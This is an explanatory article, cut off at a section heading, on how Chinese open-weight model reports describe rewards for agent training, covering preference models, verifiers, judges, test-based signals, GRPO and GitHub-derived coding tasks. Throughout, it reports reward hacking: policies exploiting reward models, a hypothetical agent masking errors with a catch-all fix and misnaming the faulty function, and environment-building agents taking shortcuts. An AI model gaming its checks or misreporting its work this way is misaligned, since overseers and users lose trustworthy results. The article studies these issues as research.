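# What open-weight model reports disclose about how agents are rewarded in training

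## What is a reward in agent training, and which documents describe it?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Alibaba (Qwen) and Zhipu AI (GLM) have released many of the best-known ones. They usually publish the weights with a technical report on how they built the model. Through 2025, these reports devoted more and more space to agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent runs commands, searches the web or edits files, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task or can't continue.

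Developers train agents partly with rewards. A reward is a number that scores an attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The number can come from a program, another language model, or a model of what people like. Because these can score the same work differently, it matters which one a developer used and whether the developer disclosed it.

### How a pretrained model becomes an agent

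In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one, from a very large body of text. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports using 23 trillion tokens for the model of that name from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion for Moonshot's model. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions and isn't connected to the outside world.

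A model calls tools by writing text in an agreed format. *GLM-4.5* gives an example in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Beijing and Shanghai. The model writes the name of a function, a city and a date between agreed markers. A program outside the model detects the markers, runs the function and adds the result to the text (sunny and 26C for Beijing), and the model continues from there. A coding agent uses the same loop, with file edits and test runs in place of weather lookups. The full record of one attempt, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the environment returned, is called a trajectory. Trajectories can be long, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) mentions agents that run for hundreds of reasoning steps.

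Supervised fine-tuning teaches the convention. Developers collect example trajectories and train the model to reproduce them token by token, without a reward. The GLM-4.5 team calls its first, small round a "cold start", meant to give the model enough chat, reasoning and tool-use ability for the next stage. A later round uses millions of samples. Much of the agent data is synthetic. The team gathered real tools, had language models simulate more tools and write tasks for them, and then had existing models attempt the tasks. Where a task needed several rounds of conversation, another language model played the user.

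The team also filters the samples the model learns to imitate, a practice called rejection sampling. It drops truncated or malformed samples, checks answers where an objective answer exists, and for tool use confirms that the trajectory reached the expected end state. The program that runs this last check could also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The difference is that reinforcement learning also uses the failed samples, which rejection sampling discards.

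In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, makes its own attempts, or trajectories. Each trajectory is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring trajectories more likely and the rest less likely. The policy can therefore learn ways of working that no example contained. Some of these will score well without doing what the scorer was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking.

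Developers arrange the stages differently. *GLM-5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general tasks. Its pipeline uses distillation (training a model to reproduce another model's outputs or token probabilities) along the way so that the policy keeps its earlier skills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trains a single final model to match the experts' token probabilities on text the final model writes itself, so the rewards influence the released model indirectly, through the experts.

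Post-training is now a substantial part of model training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of the pretraining budget, along with over 1,800 synthetic environments and 85,000 prompts for agent training.

### Four sources of reward

A **preference reward model** predicts which of two answers people would choose. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record their choices, and fit a model that gives each answer a score. In the usual form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score above zero does not mean that an answer is acceptable.

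A **verifier** is a program or rule that checks a result. It may compare a final number with the known answer, count the words in a reply, or run a unit test, which calls a piece of code and checks what it returns. Good prose doesn't affect the outcome, but a verifier checks only what someone could express as a rule.

A **judge** is a language model that grades an output or a whole trajectory, with or without a reference answer. It often uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. When the judge writes out an evaluation and its verdict serves as the reward, the reports call it a generative reward model. Judges can grade work that nobody knows how to write a rule for, but they make the mistakes language models make. For example, they may give an answer a higher score because it is long or sounds confident.

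An **environment success signal** is based on the state of the environment after the agent stops, such as whether the tests pass on the changed code or whether the database shows the order as cancelled. The agent's own account of its work doesn't count. This signal is hard to distinguish from a verifier, because some program has to read the state, and unit tests can serve as either. It helps to use "environment success signal" for checks on what the agent changed and "verifier" for checks on what it submitted.

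### One bug fix, four verdicts

Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes when the basket is empty. A user asks an agent to fix the bug, name the function at fault and explain what went wrong. The bug is in a function called `average_discount`, which divides by the number of items in the basket.

In one attempt, the catch-all fix, the agent never opens that function. Instead, it wraps the whole checkout in a rule that returns a total of zero whenever an error occurs. The crash disappears and the project's tests pass, but a corrupted price will now also produce a total of zero, without a warning. In a friendly, well-formatted reply, the agent blames the wrong function for the crash.

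In another attempt, the root-cause fix, the agent finds `average_discount`, makes it return zero for an empty basket, and reports this fix in one curt sentence. It also changes how the shop prints totals, so an old test that expects "0" gets "0.00" and fails.

The judge's rubric has four criteria: the change repairs the cause, it leaves other errors visible, the explanation is true, and the user can easily follow it. The catch-all fix meets only the last of these and the root-cause fix meets the other three. With invented but plausible scores, the verdicts look like this:

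| Source of reward | What it reads | Catch-all fix | Root-cause fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment success signal | Test results after the change | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier (answer match) | The function named in the reply | 0 | 1 |
| Judge with rubric | The changed code and the reply | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Preference reward model | The request and the reply | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Two graders score the catch-all fix higher, and two score the root-cause fix higher. The preference reward model's gap of 1.7 means it predicts that about 85% of people would pick the friendly reply. No grader has malfunctioned, since a test did fail and people who see only the two replies may well prefer the friendly one. The judge does fairly well, but only because the example assumes it reads the code correctly. A real judge could miss the catch-all rule or accept the confident explanation without checking it.

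A developer can close some of these gaps. The catch-all fix would fail an added test with a corrupted price, and raters who saw the code as well as the reply would probably give lower ratings. But someone has to think of that test before training starts, and of similar tests for tens of thousands of other tasks.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

How much a policy can learn from a reward depends on how often it already solves the task. A score of 1 is more useful on a task that the policy nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. Training therefore needs a baseline, and a common way to get one is to have the policy attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, works this way, and both *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *DeepSeek-V4* use it.

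*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the calculation. Each attempt in the group gets a reward, and then:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the mean reward of the group

If the test suite alone scores four attempts at the bug fix and one passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the mean is 0.25. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Advantages calculated this way always add up to zero. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in each failed attempt a third as strongly.

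Every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage. If the successful attempt opened two irrelevant files before finding the right one, those steps also get +0.75. A correct diagnosis gets −0.25 if the attempt failed because of a botched edit. Over many groups these errors should average out, since useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But the longer the trajectory, the more steps share the same advantage and the weaker the signal about each one.

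Two mechanisms limit how far a single group of attempts can move the policy. The first, clipping, compares each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the policy that produced the attempt. Once the ratio between them reaches a set limit, pushing it further does not improve the training objective. With a limit of 20%, for example, if the probability of a token in a successful attempt has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, raising it further brings no benefit. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. DeepSeek found that the best strength for this penalty varies by domain, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in mathematics.

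If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed. The reward therefore only works on tasks of middling difficulty. If the policy solves a task half the time, a group of four contains both successes and failures in 87.5% of cases. At a success rate of 5%, the figure drops to about 19%, and at 1% to about 4%. With sixteen attempts, the 5% task yields a mixed group about 56% of the time, but each extra attempt requires another full run of the environment. The need for mixed groups is also a good reason for the cold start, because a policy that can't yet produce a valid tool call will fail every attempt and leave reinforcement learning with nothing to compare.

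Judges and preference reward models reduce the problem because they give partial credit. Four failed fixes might score 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and the policy can then learn from the least bad of them. Preference scores have no natural zero, but this doesn't matter because adding 10 to every reward in the group leaves the advantages unchanged. Noise in the scores also affects training. If a judge gives four equally poor attempts 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the policy still moves towards the two that scored 0.3. Subtracting the group's mean gives advantages of only plus or minus 0.05. The original form of GRPO also divided by the group's standard deviation, here 0.05, which would raise the advantages to plus or minus 1. The version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* omits that division.

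On long tasks, the policy may have changed by the time the algorithm uses an attempt. DeepSeek therefore ignores an attempt if its advantage is negative and it has become too unlikely under the current policy. It reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it or destabilize training.

The Qwen team trained its mid-2025 models with a modified version of GRPO that it calls Group Sequence Policy Optimization, according to *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance* by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

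### Open weights, open training and the documents

Open weights let anyone who downloads a model run it, fine-tune it further and test how it behaves. Open training would also mean publishing the data, tasks, environments, training code and graders used to produce those weights. The graders are the test suites, the judge's instructions, the rubrics and the preference reward models. Without the graders, an outsider can't rescore a training trajectory the way the developer scored it.

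The releases fall at different points between the two. Moonshot published both the base and post-trained checkpoints of Kimi K2, so that researchers can compare the model before and after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For K2.5, it announced only the post-trained checkpoint. It released Kimi K3's weights with infrastructure code, including tools for running agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026). Zhipu released a toolkit for reproducing GLM-4.5's benchmark results. These materials are useful, but none of them is a grader. The terminology is slightly confusing because *Kimi K2.5* introduces an "open-source" model, while the model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* uses the more exact term "open-weight".

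Outsiders learn about rewards mainly from what developers write, and they can't check those accounts against the training runs. The amount of detail depends on the kind of document. A full report has sections on data and training, a blog post or release note announces a product, and a model card is the short page that accompanies the download. Full reports also differ in how much they omit. The earliest ones below, on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Qwen3, matter because later designs build on them. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a smaller successor to Qwen3-Coder, with 80 billion parameters instead of 480 billion.

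| Developer | Model | Date of document | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Full report |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Full report |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Release note and model card |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Full report |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | Full report on a preview version |
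| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Full report |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025, revised February 2026 | Full report by Bai and colleagues |
| Moonshot AI | *Kimi K2.5* | February 2026 | Full report |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Blog post, then full report |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | May 2025 | Full report |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | Blog post and model card |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2026 | Full report |
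| Zhipu AI | *GLM-4.5* | August 2025 | Full report |
| Zhipu AI | *GLM-5* | February 2026 | Full report |

The report on Kimi K3, *Kimi K3* (2026), came out on 27 July 2026, 11 days after the model was announced. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), which lists the release dates of the models it tested, gives 16 July as K3's. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July and left the details of training to the coming report. So DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the training data and methods as undisclosed.

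Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3-Coder in a blog post on 22 July 2025, and no full report on the model seems to have followed. The post, as quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, describes reinforcement learning over long tasks with many rounds of tool use, and a system that ran 20,000 environments in parallel. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* adds that the model was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, but lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. If the blog post doesn't mention a kind of reward, that is weak evidence that Alibaba didn't use it.

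DeepSeek disclosed even less about agent training for DeepSeek-V3.1, which it released on 21 August 2025 as a "first step toward the agent era". In its announcement, a list of bullet points, DeepSeek (2025) says only that post-training improved tool use and multi-step tasks. There appears to be no separate report. When DeepSeek (2025) announced V3.2 on 1 December, it linked to a report that also gives some information about V3.1. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the last version of V3.1, called Terminus, had the same post-training strategy as the experimental V3.2-Exp, and V3.2 kept that model's pipeline. Some of what DeepSeek wrote about V3.2 therefore probably holds for late V3.1 too. This inference is weaker for the August release, and it doesn't extend to the synthetic agent tasks, because DeepSeek presented the method behind them as new in V3.2.

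## Why did developers move from rated answers to checked results?

For several years, developers usually finished training a chat model in two steps. They fine-tuned it on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with a preference reward model to teach it to write answers people would probably rate highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known example, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same two steps as the conventional approach. In the agent reports of mid-2025, developers put more weight on checked results, such as tests that pass and answers that match a reference.

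The reports only partly support the popular account that DeepSeek-R1 replaced reward models with rules in January 2025 and that other developers copied it. DeepSeek used rules before R1, and R1 still used reward models.

### Rules before R1

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before DeepSeek released R1, lists a "rule-based reward model" and a "model-based reward model".

DeepSeek's rule-based reward model is a verifier, despite its name. For maths problems with a definite result, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For LeetCode programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek used rules "wherever possible" because it considered them resistant to manipulation.

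The model-based reward model covered everything else. For questions with a known answer that can be phrased in many ways, it checked whether the policy's answer matched. Creative writing has no known answer, so the reward model scored the reply using only the request and the reply itself. DeepSeek trained the reward model from a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3, using data that contained each verdict and the reasoning behind it. DeepSeek says including the reasoning helps against reward hacking on some tasks.

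By December 2024, DeepSeek already preferred rule-based rewards because they are harder to cheat, a reason it repeated in January 2025. It chose which reward to use based on the type of question.

The V3 and R1 reports describe overlapping work, so their publication dates also make the sequence look neater than it was. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to help produce V3's fine-tuning examples for maths, coding contests and logic puzzles, so some version of R1 existed before the V3 report came out. DeepSeek also trained R1 from V3's base model and used the finished V3 to grade the answer pairs used for one of R1's rewards.

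### The case against neural reward models

DeepSeek's clearest test of rules is R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning in between. A short template told it to reason between one pair of markers and answer between another. Its reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

R1-Zero was rewarded for accuracy, judged by answer matching or test cases, and for format, judged by whether its reasoning sat between the right markers. If each part scores 0 or 1, a correctly formatted wrong answer earns as much as a right answer in the wrong format. Neither part assessed the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

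DeepSeek used no neural reward models to score either final results or individual steps in these reasoning tasks. It says it avoided them because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline.

The first reason matters more at the scale of R1-Zero's training, which ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. A rule that compares two numbers is unaffected by an answer's tone or layout, but a neural reward model learns from a far smaller set of examples and will score some answers too high, perhaps for those features. Over millions of attempts, the policy is likely to produce answers that exploit such an error, and each high score then makes similar answers more common.

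Relying on rules to grade answers also affected what the model practised. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* says the reasoning tasks included 26,000 maths questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are surely as good a test of reasoning as multiple-choice questions, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

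The coding tasks included 17,000 contest problems and 8,000 bug fixes, though a table in the same report seems to include the bug fixes in the 17,000. The bug fixes came from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each one, the model received the faulty code and a description of the issue, and its corrected version had to pass unit tests. The bug fixes resemble the tasks that coding agents later trained on, except that R1 couldn't use tools.

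Even a programmatic check can depend on a language model. When DeepSeek prepared the first fine-tuning examples for R1, it collected 7,655 contest problems whose original test cases were not public. An older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then filtered these tests using past submissions by human programmers. It discarded tests that gave wrong results on submissions known to be correct, and selected tests that exposed the flaws in submissions known to be incorrect.

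### The last 400 steps

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open questions. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, starting again from the V3 base model and alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It published scores for the intermediate versions. In the table, AIME measures mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, picks the model's answers over a baseline model's.

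| Version | Last training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with rules, straight from the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with rules | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rules, plus preference rewards near the end | 79.8 | 87.6 |

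Between Dev1 and Dev2, rule-based training added 15 points in mathematics and fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval. The last stage added under 2 points in mathematics and more than 25 on AlpacaEval. This is good evidence that rule-based training alone did little for the qualities chat users notice. The last stage also continued the rule-based training, so its gains can't be attributed to the preference rewards alone.

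That stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400. It says that using them for more steps may lead to reward hacking, and it shows a case where the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

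The preferences in R1's helpfulness reward came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared two answers to each request four times, with the order assigned at random. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts, dropped pairs without a clear winner, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model trained on them works like other preference reward models, but it predicts DeepSeek-V3's choices, which may differ from people's. DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines.

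DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons with a prompt in the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that also uses a language model as judge. R1's score on Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage, and some of that rise may come from training to score well with this kind of judge. People did seem to like the result, though. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

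Programmatic checks can measure what people prefer as well as what is correct. To stop R1 mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in its chain of reasoning that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek still used it because people find the output easier to read.

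### Where strict rules go wrong

Four months after R1, the Qwen team set out three types of reward for the general stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning. As *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains, each has its own use:

- Rules check things like format and simple instructions. The team says that well-designed rules are highly precise and prevent reward hacking.
- A judge, the earlier model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares the response with a reference answer.
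- A preference reward model, trained on human preference data, scores responses when there is no reference answer. The team credits it with making the model more engaging and helpful.

The reason for the judge is that a strict rule can reject a correct answer over its wording. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the policy writes "one half", a simple text match gives it 0. In a group where other attempts earn 1, training then makes this correct attempt less likely. A judge can recognize that the two answers are the same, but the policy may learn to fool the judge, which was DeepSeek's worry about neural reward models.

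The general stage also covered agent ability, which the Qwen team describes as calling tools correctly through their designated interfaces. A rule can easily check the form of a call, but it is harder to check whether the call helped with the user's task. Later agent reports dealt with that problem more directly.

### The reasons in the agent reports

*GLM-4.5* gives the most explicit reason for training agents on checkable tasks. It says that human feedback had made models better at following instructions, and that reinforcement learning on maths and programming contests had improved their reasoning. It describes agents for web search and coding as a natural next step because "every action or answer can be automatically checked". According to the report, this supplies "dense, reliable rewards" and allows training to be scaled up.

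"Reliable" is plausible, and the team has some evidence that reliability matters. In an experiment on a smaller model, training only on multiple-choice science questions that experts had verified gave better results than training on a larger set of mixed quality. But these were reasoning questions, so the result supports the claim about agents only by analogy.

"Dense" fits the team's own method less well. In reinforcement learning, a dense reward normally gives feedback at many points during an attempt, and a sparse one gives it rarely. GLM-4.5's search agent gets one reward for the whole attempt, based on whether its final answer is correct, rather than a score for each search. Coding tasks rely mainly on test cases. The only check during the attempt is for malformed tool calls, which end it with a reward of zero. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of how models learn to act as agents,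 calls rewards based only on the final answer "sparse yet unambiguous", which describes GLM-4.5's search and coding agents better. Perhaps the team meant that every attempt gets a score, however many attempts there are. That would at least explain the link to scaling, since human raters couldn't score that many.

The team also reports that training on search and software engineering improved other skills, including general tool use and command-line tasks. If so, a developer doesn't need a check for every kind of task, because training on a few well-checked kinds will improve the rest. This could be the best argument for the approach, but the team gives no figures with the claim.

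In making Moonshot's case for Kimi K2, Bai and colleagues first write that examples of multi-step planning and tool use are rare in natural text and costly to produce in quantity. They want models to learn from interaction so that human-written data no longer limits what the models can do. A central premise of their case is that reinforcement learning generalizes better than fine-tuning, though they say only that it "is believed to" do so.

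Moonshot also uses checkable tasks to train the judge of uncheckable ones. K2 acts as its own critic, ranking its own answers to open-ended requests such as creative writing. It first learns to judge from preference data during fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with K2's attempts at checkable tasks. If the critic prefers a wrong solution to a maths problem over a correct one, the known answer reveals the mistake, and training can correct it without a human rater.

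This may answer DeepSeek's second objection, that retraining a reward model takes too many resources. Moonshot retrains its critic continually, but it uses verifiable tasks that are already part of the training run and come with their own labels. The transfer from one kind of judgement to another is more doubtful. A critic that gets better at spotting false statements in mathematics may well get better at spotting them in an essay, but it is less clear why it would get better at choosing between two poems. Bai and colleagues claim improvements in several areas, including creative writing, but give no measurements to support the claim.

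Moonshot also uses "verifiable" loosely in K2's training. In its collection of verifiable tasks, a language model grades some instructions because they require a "nuanced understanding", and a trained judge checks for unsupported factual claims. Both models are judges by this report's definitions. The move to checked results was partly a move from one kind of model-based reward to another, in which the model judges narrower questions.

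### How much did rules replace?

*DeepSeek-Inspired Exploration of RL-based LLMs and Synergy with Wireless Networks* (2025), a survey, describes R1's method as replacing the reward model with predefined rules and removing the need for supervised fine-tuning. That is true of R1-Zero but not of R1, the model that most people used, which went through supervised fine-tuning twice and was also trained with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

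The surveys also offer explanations that go further than the reports. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover R1) says that preference rewards became feasible only after the earlier stages had made R1's reasoning solid. This may be true, but DeepSeek says it limited them to the last 400 steps because longer exposure may lead to reward hacking. The survey's explanation implies that a developer with a strong reasoning model could use preference rewards for as long as it liked, whereas DeepSeek's implies that even a strong model might eventually exploit them.

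*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of how models learn from rewards, attributes the prominence of training with rules to R1's success. The timing fits, and R1's results would have given any developer a reason to try rules, but the agent reports don't attribute their own methods to R1's success. The GLM-4.5 team cites earlier work on maths and programming contests in general. Bai and colleagues say that K2's reinforcement learning builds on Kimi k1.5, whose report came out in the same month as R1's.

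K2 takes its training algorithm from k1.5. Like GRPO, the algorithm compares several attempts at a problem, and training tries to make this quantity small for each of them:

(reward − mean reward of the group − τ × log(new probability / old probability))²

The constant τ sets how cautious the updates are. With τ at 1 and the advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 from the earlier bug-fix example, the quantity reaches zero when the successful attempt is about 2.1 times as likely as before and each failed one is about 0.78 times as likely. The formula works with rewards from any source. For K2, Moonshot added many more verifiable tasks and also introduced the self-critic. Its use of both checks and model judgement grew between k1.5 and K2, so it is hard to say that checks replaced model judgement.

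R1's success doesn't prove that accurate rules made the difference, because a rising benchmark score can't show by itself how much of the gain came from accurate grading. *Sailing by the Stars* notes a finding that random or even incorrect rewards can work like correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. In those cases, reinforcement learning probably brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining, and the accuracy of the reward matters less than it seems. DeepSeek itself concludes that pretrained models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning, but it considers a reliable verifier essential to unlocking it. It would also be surprising if random rewards could take a model as far as R1-Zero went.

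For agents, the timing may have had more to do with engineering than with a change of mind about reward models. In January, DeepSeek already had thousands of GitHub issues with unit tests, but it couldn't run the tests fast enough. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, while its score on AIME, a math competition, was about twice V3's. DeepSeek explains that software tasks take so long to evaluate that it hadn't applied large-scale reinforcement learning to them extensively. It proposed running the evaluations in parallel with training. By that summer, Moonshot could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once, and the GLM-4.5 team had some processors generating attempts continuously while others did the training.

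## How do coding agents earn their reward?

Coding agents earn most of their reward by changing a program so that a set of tests passes. The tasks come largely from GitHub, where people report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Someone with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers accept or reject it. Accepted pull requests often add tests too. For many old bugs, then, anyone can download a description of the problem, the accepted fix and tests that check the fix.

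The reports on GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next all describe tasks built from this material. *GLM-4.5* does little more than list pull requests, issues, and unit tests that run inside a "hardened sandbox", an isolated computing environment where an agent that deletes the wrong files does no damage elsewhere. The later reports explain in much more detail how an old issue becomes a source of reward.

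### From an issue to a training task

No single account covers every step in detail, but together they describe this process:

1. The developer collects issues along with the pull requests that resolved them, and discards the poor ones. DeepSeek mined millions of pairs for V3.2. It used rules and a language model to keep those with a reasonable description, a fix that matches it, and tests.
2. An agent or a program rebuilds the project as it stood before the fix. It has to find the right version of every library the code depends on, and a command that runs the tests. The result is usually a Docker image, a package that can start the same environment afresh for each attempt.
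3. The developer adds the tests from the pull request and runs the suite twice, once on the old code and once with the accepted fix in place. Tests that fail on the old code and pass with the fix are "fail-to-pass" tests, and they detect the bug.
4. Tests that pass both times are "pass-to-pass" tests. They protect the rest of the program, so a good fix must leave them passing.
5. The agent receives the issue and the old code, without the accepted fix. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops or reaches a limit. The limit is 200 rounds in *SWE-Universe* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team about producing such tasks in very large numbers.
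6. A script runs the selected tests on the code the agent left behind and turns the results into a number.

That number is an environment success signal.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a calendar app has a bug that makes events repeating on the 31st disappear in months with 30 days. The accepted fix moves these events to the last day of the month, and the tests added with the fix bring the suite's total to 240.

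On the old code, 231 tests pass and 9 fail. With the accepted fix, those 231 still pass, and so do 4 of the 9 that failed. The other 5 still fail, perhaps because they need an internet connection that the sandbox doesn't have. The developer leaves them out because they can't be used to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

DeepSeek accepts an environment only if the known fix makes at least one failing test pass and breaks none. This environment qualifies, with four and zero. Four agents then try the task:

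| Attempt | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Reward | Share of the 235 tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 4 of 4 | 231 of 231 | 1 | 100% |
| Fix that breaks another test | 4 of 4 | 230 of 231 | 0 | 99.6% |
| Half a fix | 2 of 4 | 231 of 231 | 0 | 99.1% |
| No change | 0 of 4 | 231 of 231 | 0 | 98.3% |

In the fix that breaks another test, the agent changed a shared function that moves a date forward by a month. Reminders also use that function, so an old reminder test now fails. The attempt fixes the bug in the issue but earns no more reward than doing nothing.

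Rewarding the share of tests passed would be worse than this strict rule, even though the rule seems harsh. Doing nothing would earn 0.983, and the mean of the four attempts would be about 0.993. The patch that breaks reminders would then have an advantage of +0.003, so training would make it slightly more likely. Under the strict rule, its advantage is −0.25. Counting only the fail-to-pass tests wouldn't penalize the patch either, because it passes all four of those tests and would get full marks.

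A developer could give partial credit more carefully by setting the reward to the share of fail-to-pass tests that pass, or to 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails. The half fix would earn 0.5 and the patch that breaks reminders would still earn 0. The accounts of software tasks for GLM-4.5, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 don't mention such a scheme. The closest is a remark by Bai and colleagues that K2's sandboxes give feedback through "test suite pass rates", which could mean the share of tests passed. But they were describing how Moonshot produced fine-tuning examples, so the remark may have nothing to do with K2's reward.

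*SWE-Universe* states the all-or-nothing rule explicitly and uses the evaluation script's pass or fail result directly as the reward. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model outside the four main families, also describes a verifier that uses both kinds of test. DeepSeek says only that V3.2's agent tasks have a "rule-based outcome reward", but its rule for accepting environments would make little sense if breaking other tests did not affect the reward.

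Under the strict rule, the policy learns nothing from a group of attempts with no complete fix, however close one of them came. The Qwen researchers tried to avoid this by having the model attempt the tasks before training and removing those that were too hard or too easy for it.

### What the known fix can prove

Running the known human fix is a quick and useful way to check an environment. DeepSeek rejects the environment if the fix doesn't turn any test from failing to passing, as happens when a missing library keeps every test from starting. It also rejects a project if the fix broke something. This is sensible, because an agent that found the same fix would score 0.

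But the check shows only that the tests reject the unfixed code and accept one correct solution. The tests may still reject other correct solutions or accept other wrong ones, and the agent will produce plenty of both during training.

The environments can also fail in ways that are hard to see. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a related problem with the agent that builds the model's training environments. This agent has to write a script that reliably tells the buggy code from the fixed code, and such agents sometimes took superficial shortcuts. A script might, for instance, search the source code for a line from the accepted fix without running anything. It would tell the two versions apart perfectly, but it would give a reward of 0 to any correct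 solution that didn't contain that line.

Qwen added automatic detection of verifiers that don't work and trained a dedicated model to build environments better. It also uses a quality-assurance agent to remove ambiguous tasks and tests that don't match the issue. For GLM-5, Zhipu instead adds any necessary requirements to the task description, so that a solution that follows it will also pass the tests. In the calendar example, if the issue doesn't rule out moving the event to the 1st of the next month, an agent could reasonably do that and fail the tests.

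One of Zhipu's benchmark results suggests how much ambiguous instructions can lower an agent's score. GLM-5 scored 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under each of two agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). On a version with some ambiguous instructions fixed, it scored 60.7% under one and 61.1% under the other. These are test tasks, but if a similar share of training tasks were ambiguous, the model being trained would regularly lose reward for acceptable work.

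Reading test results takes care because every language and test framework prints them differently. DeepSeek has its environments produce results in a standard format, JUnit, while Zhipu has a language model write functions that extract the results from each project's logs. DeepSeek's method looks safer, since a faulty extraction function could record a failure as a pass, but Zhipu's can handle projects that don't support JUnit.

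### What the large numbers count

Most of the developers give a figure for the scale of their coding environments, but the figures count different things.

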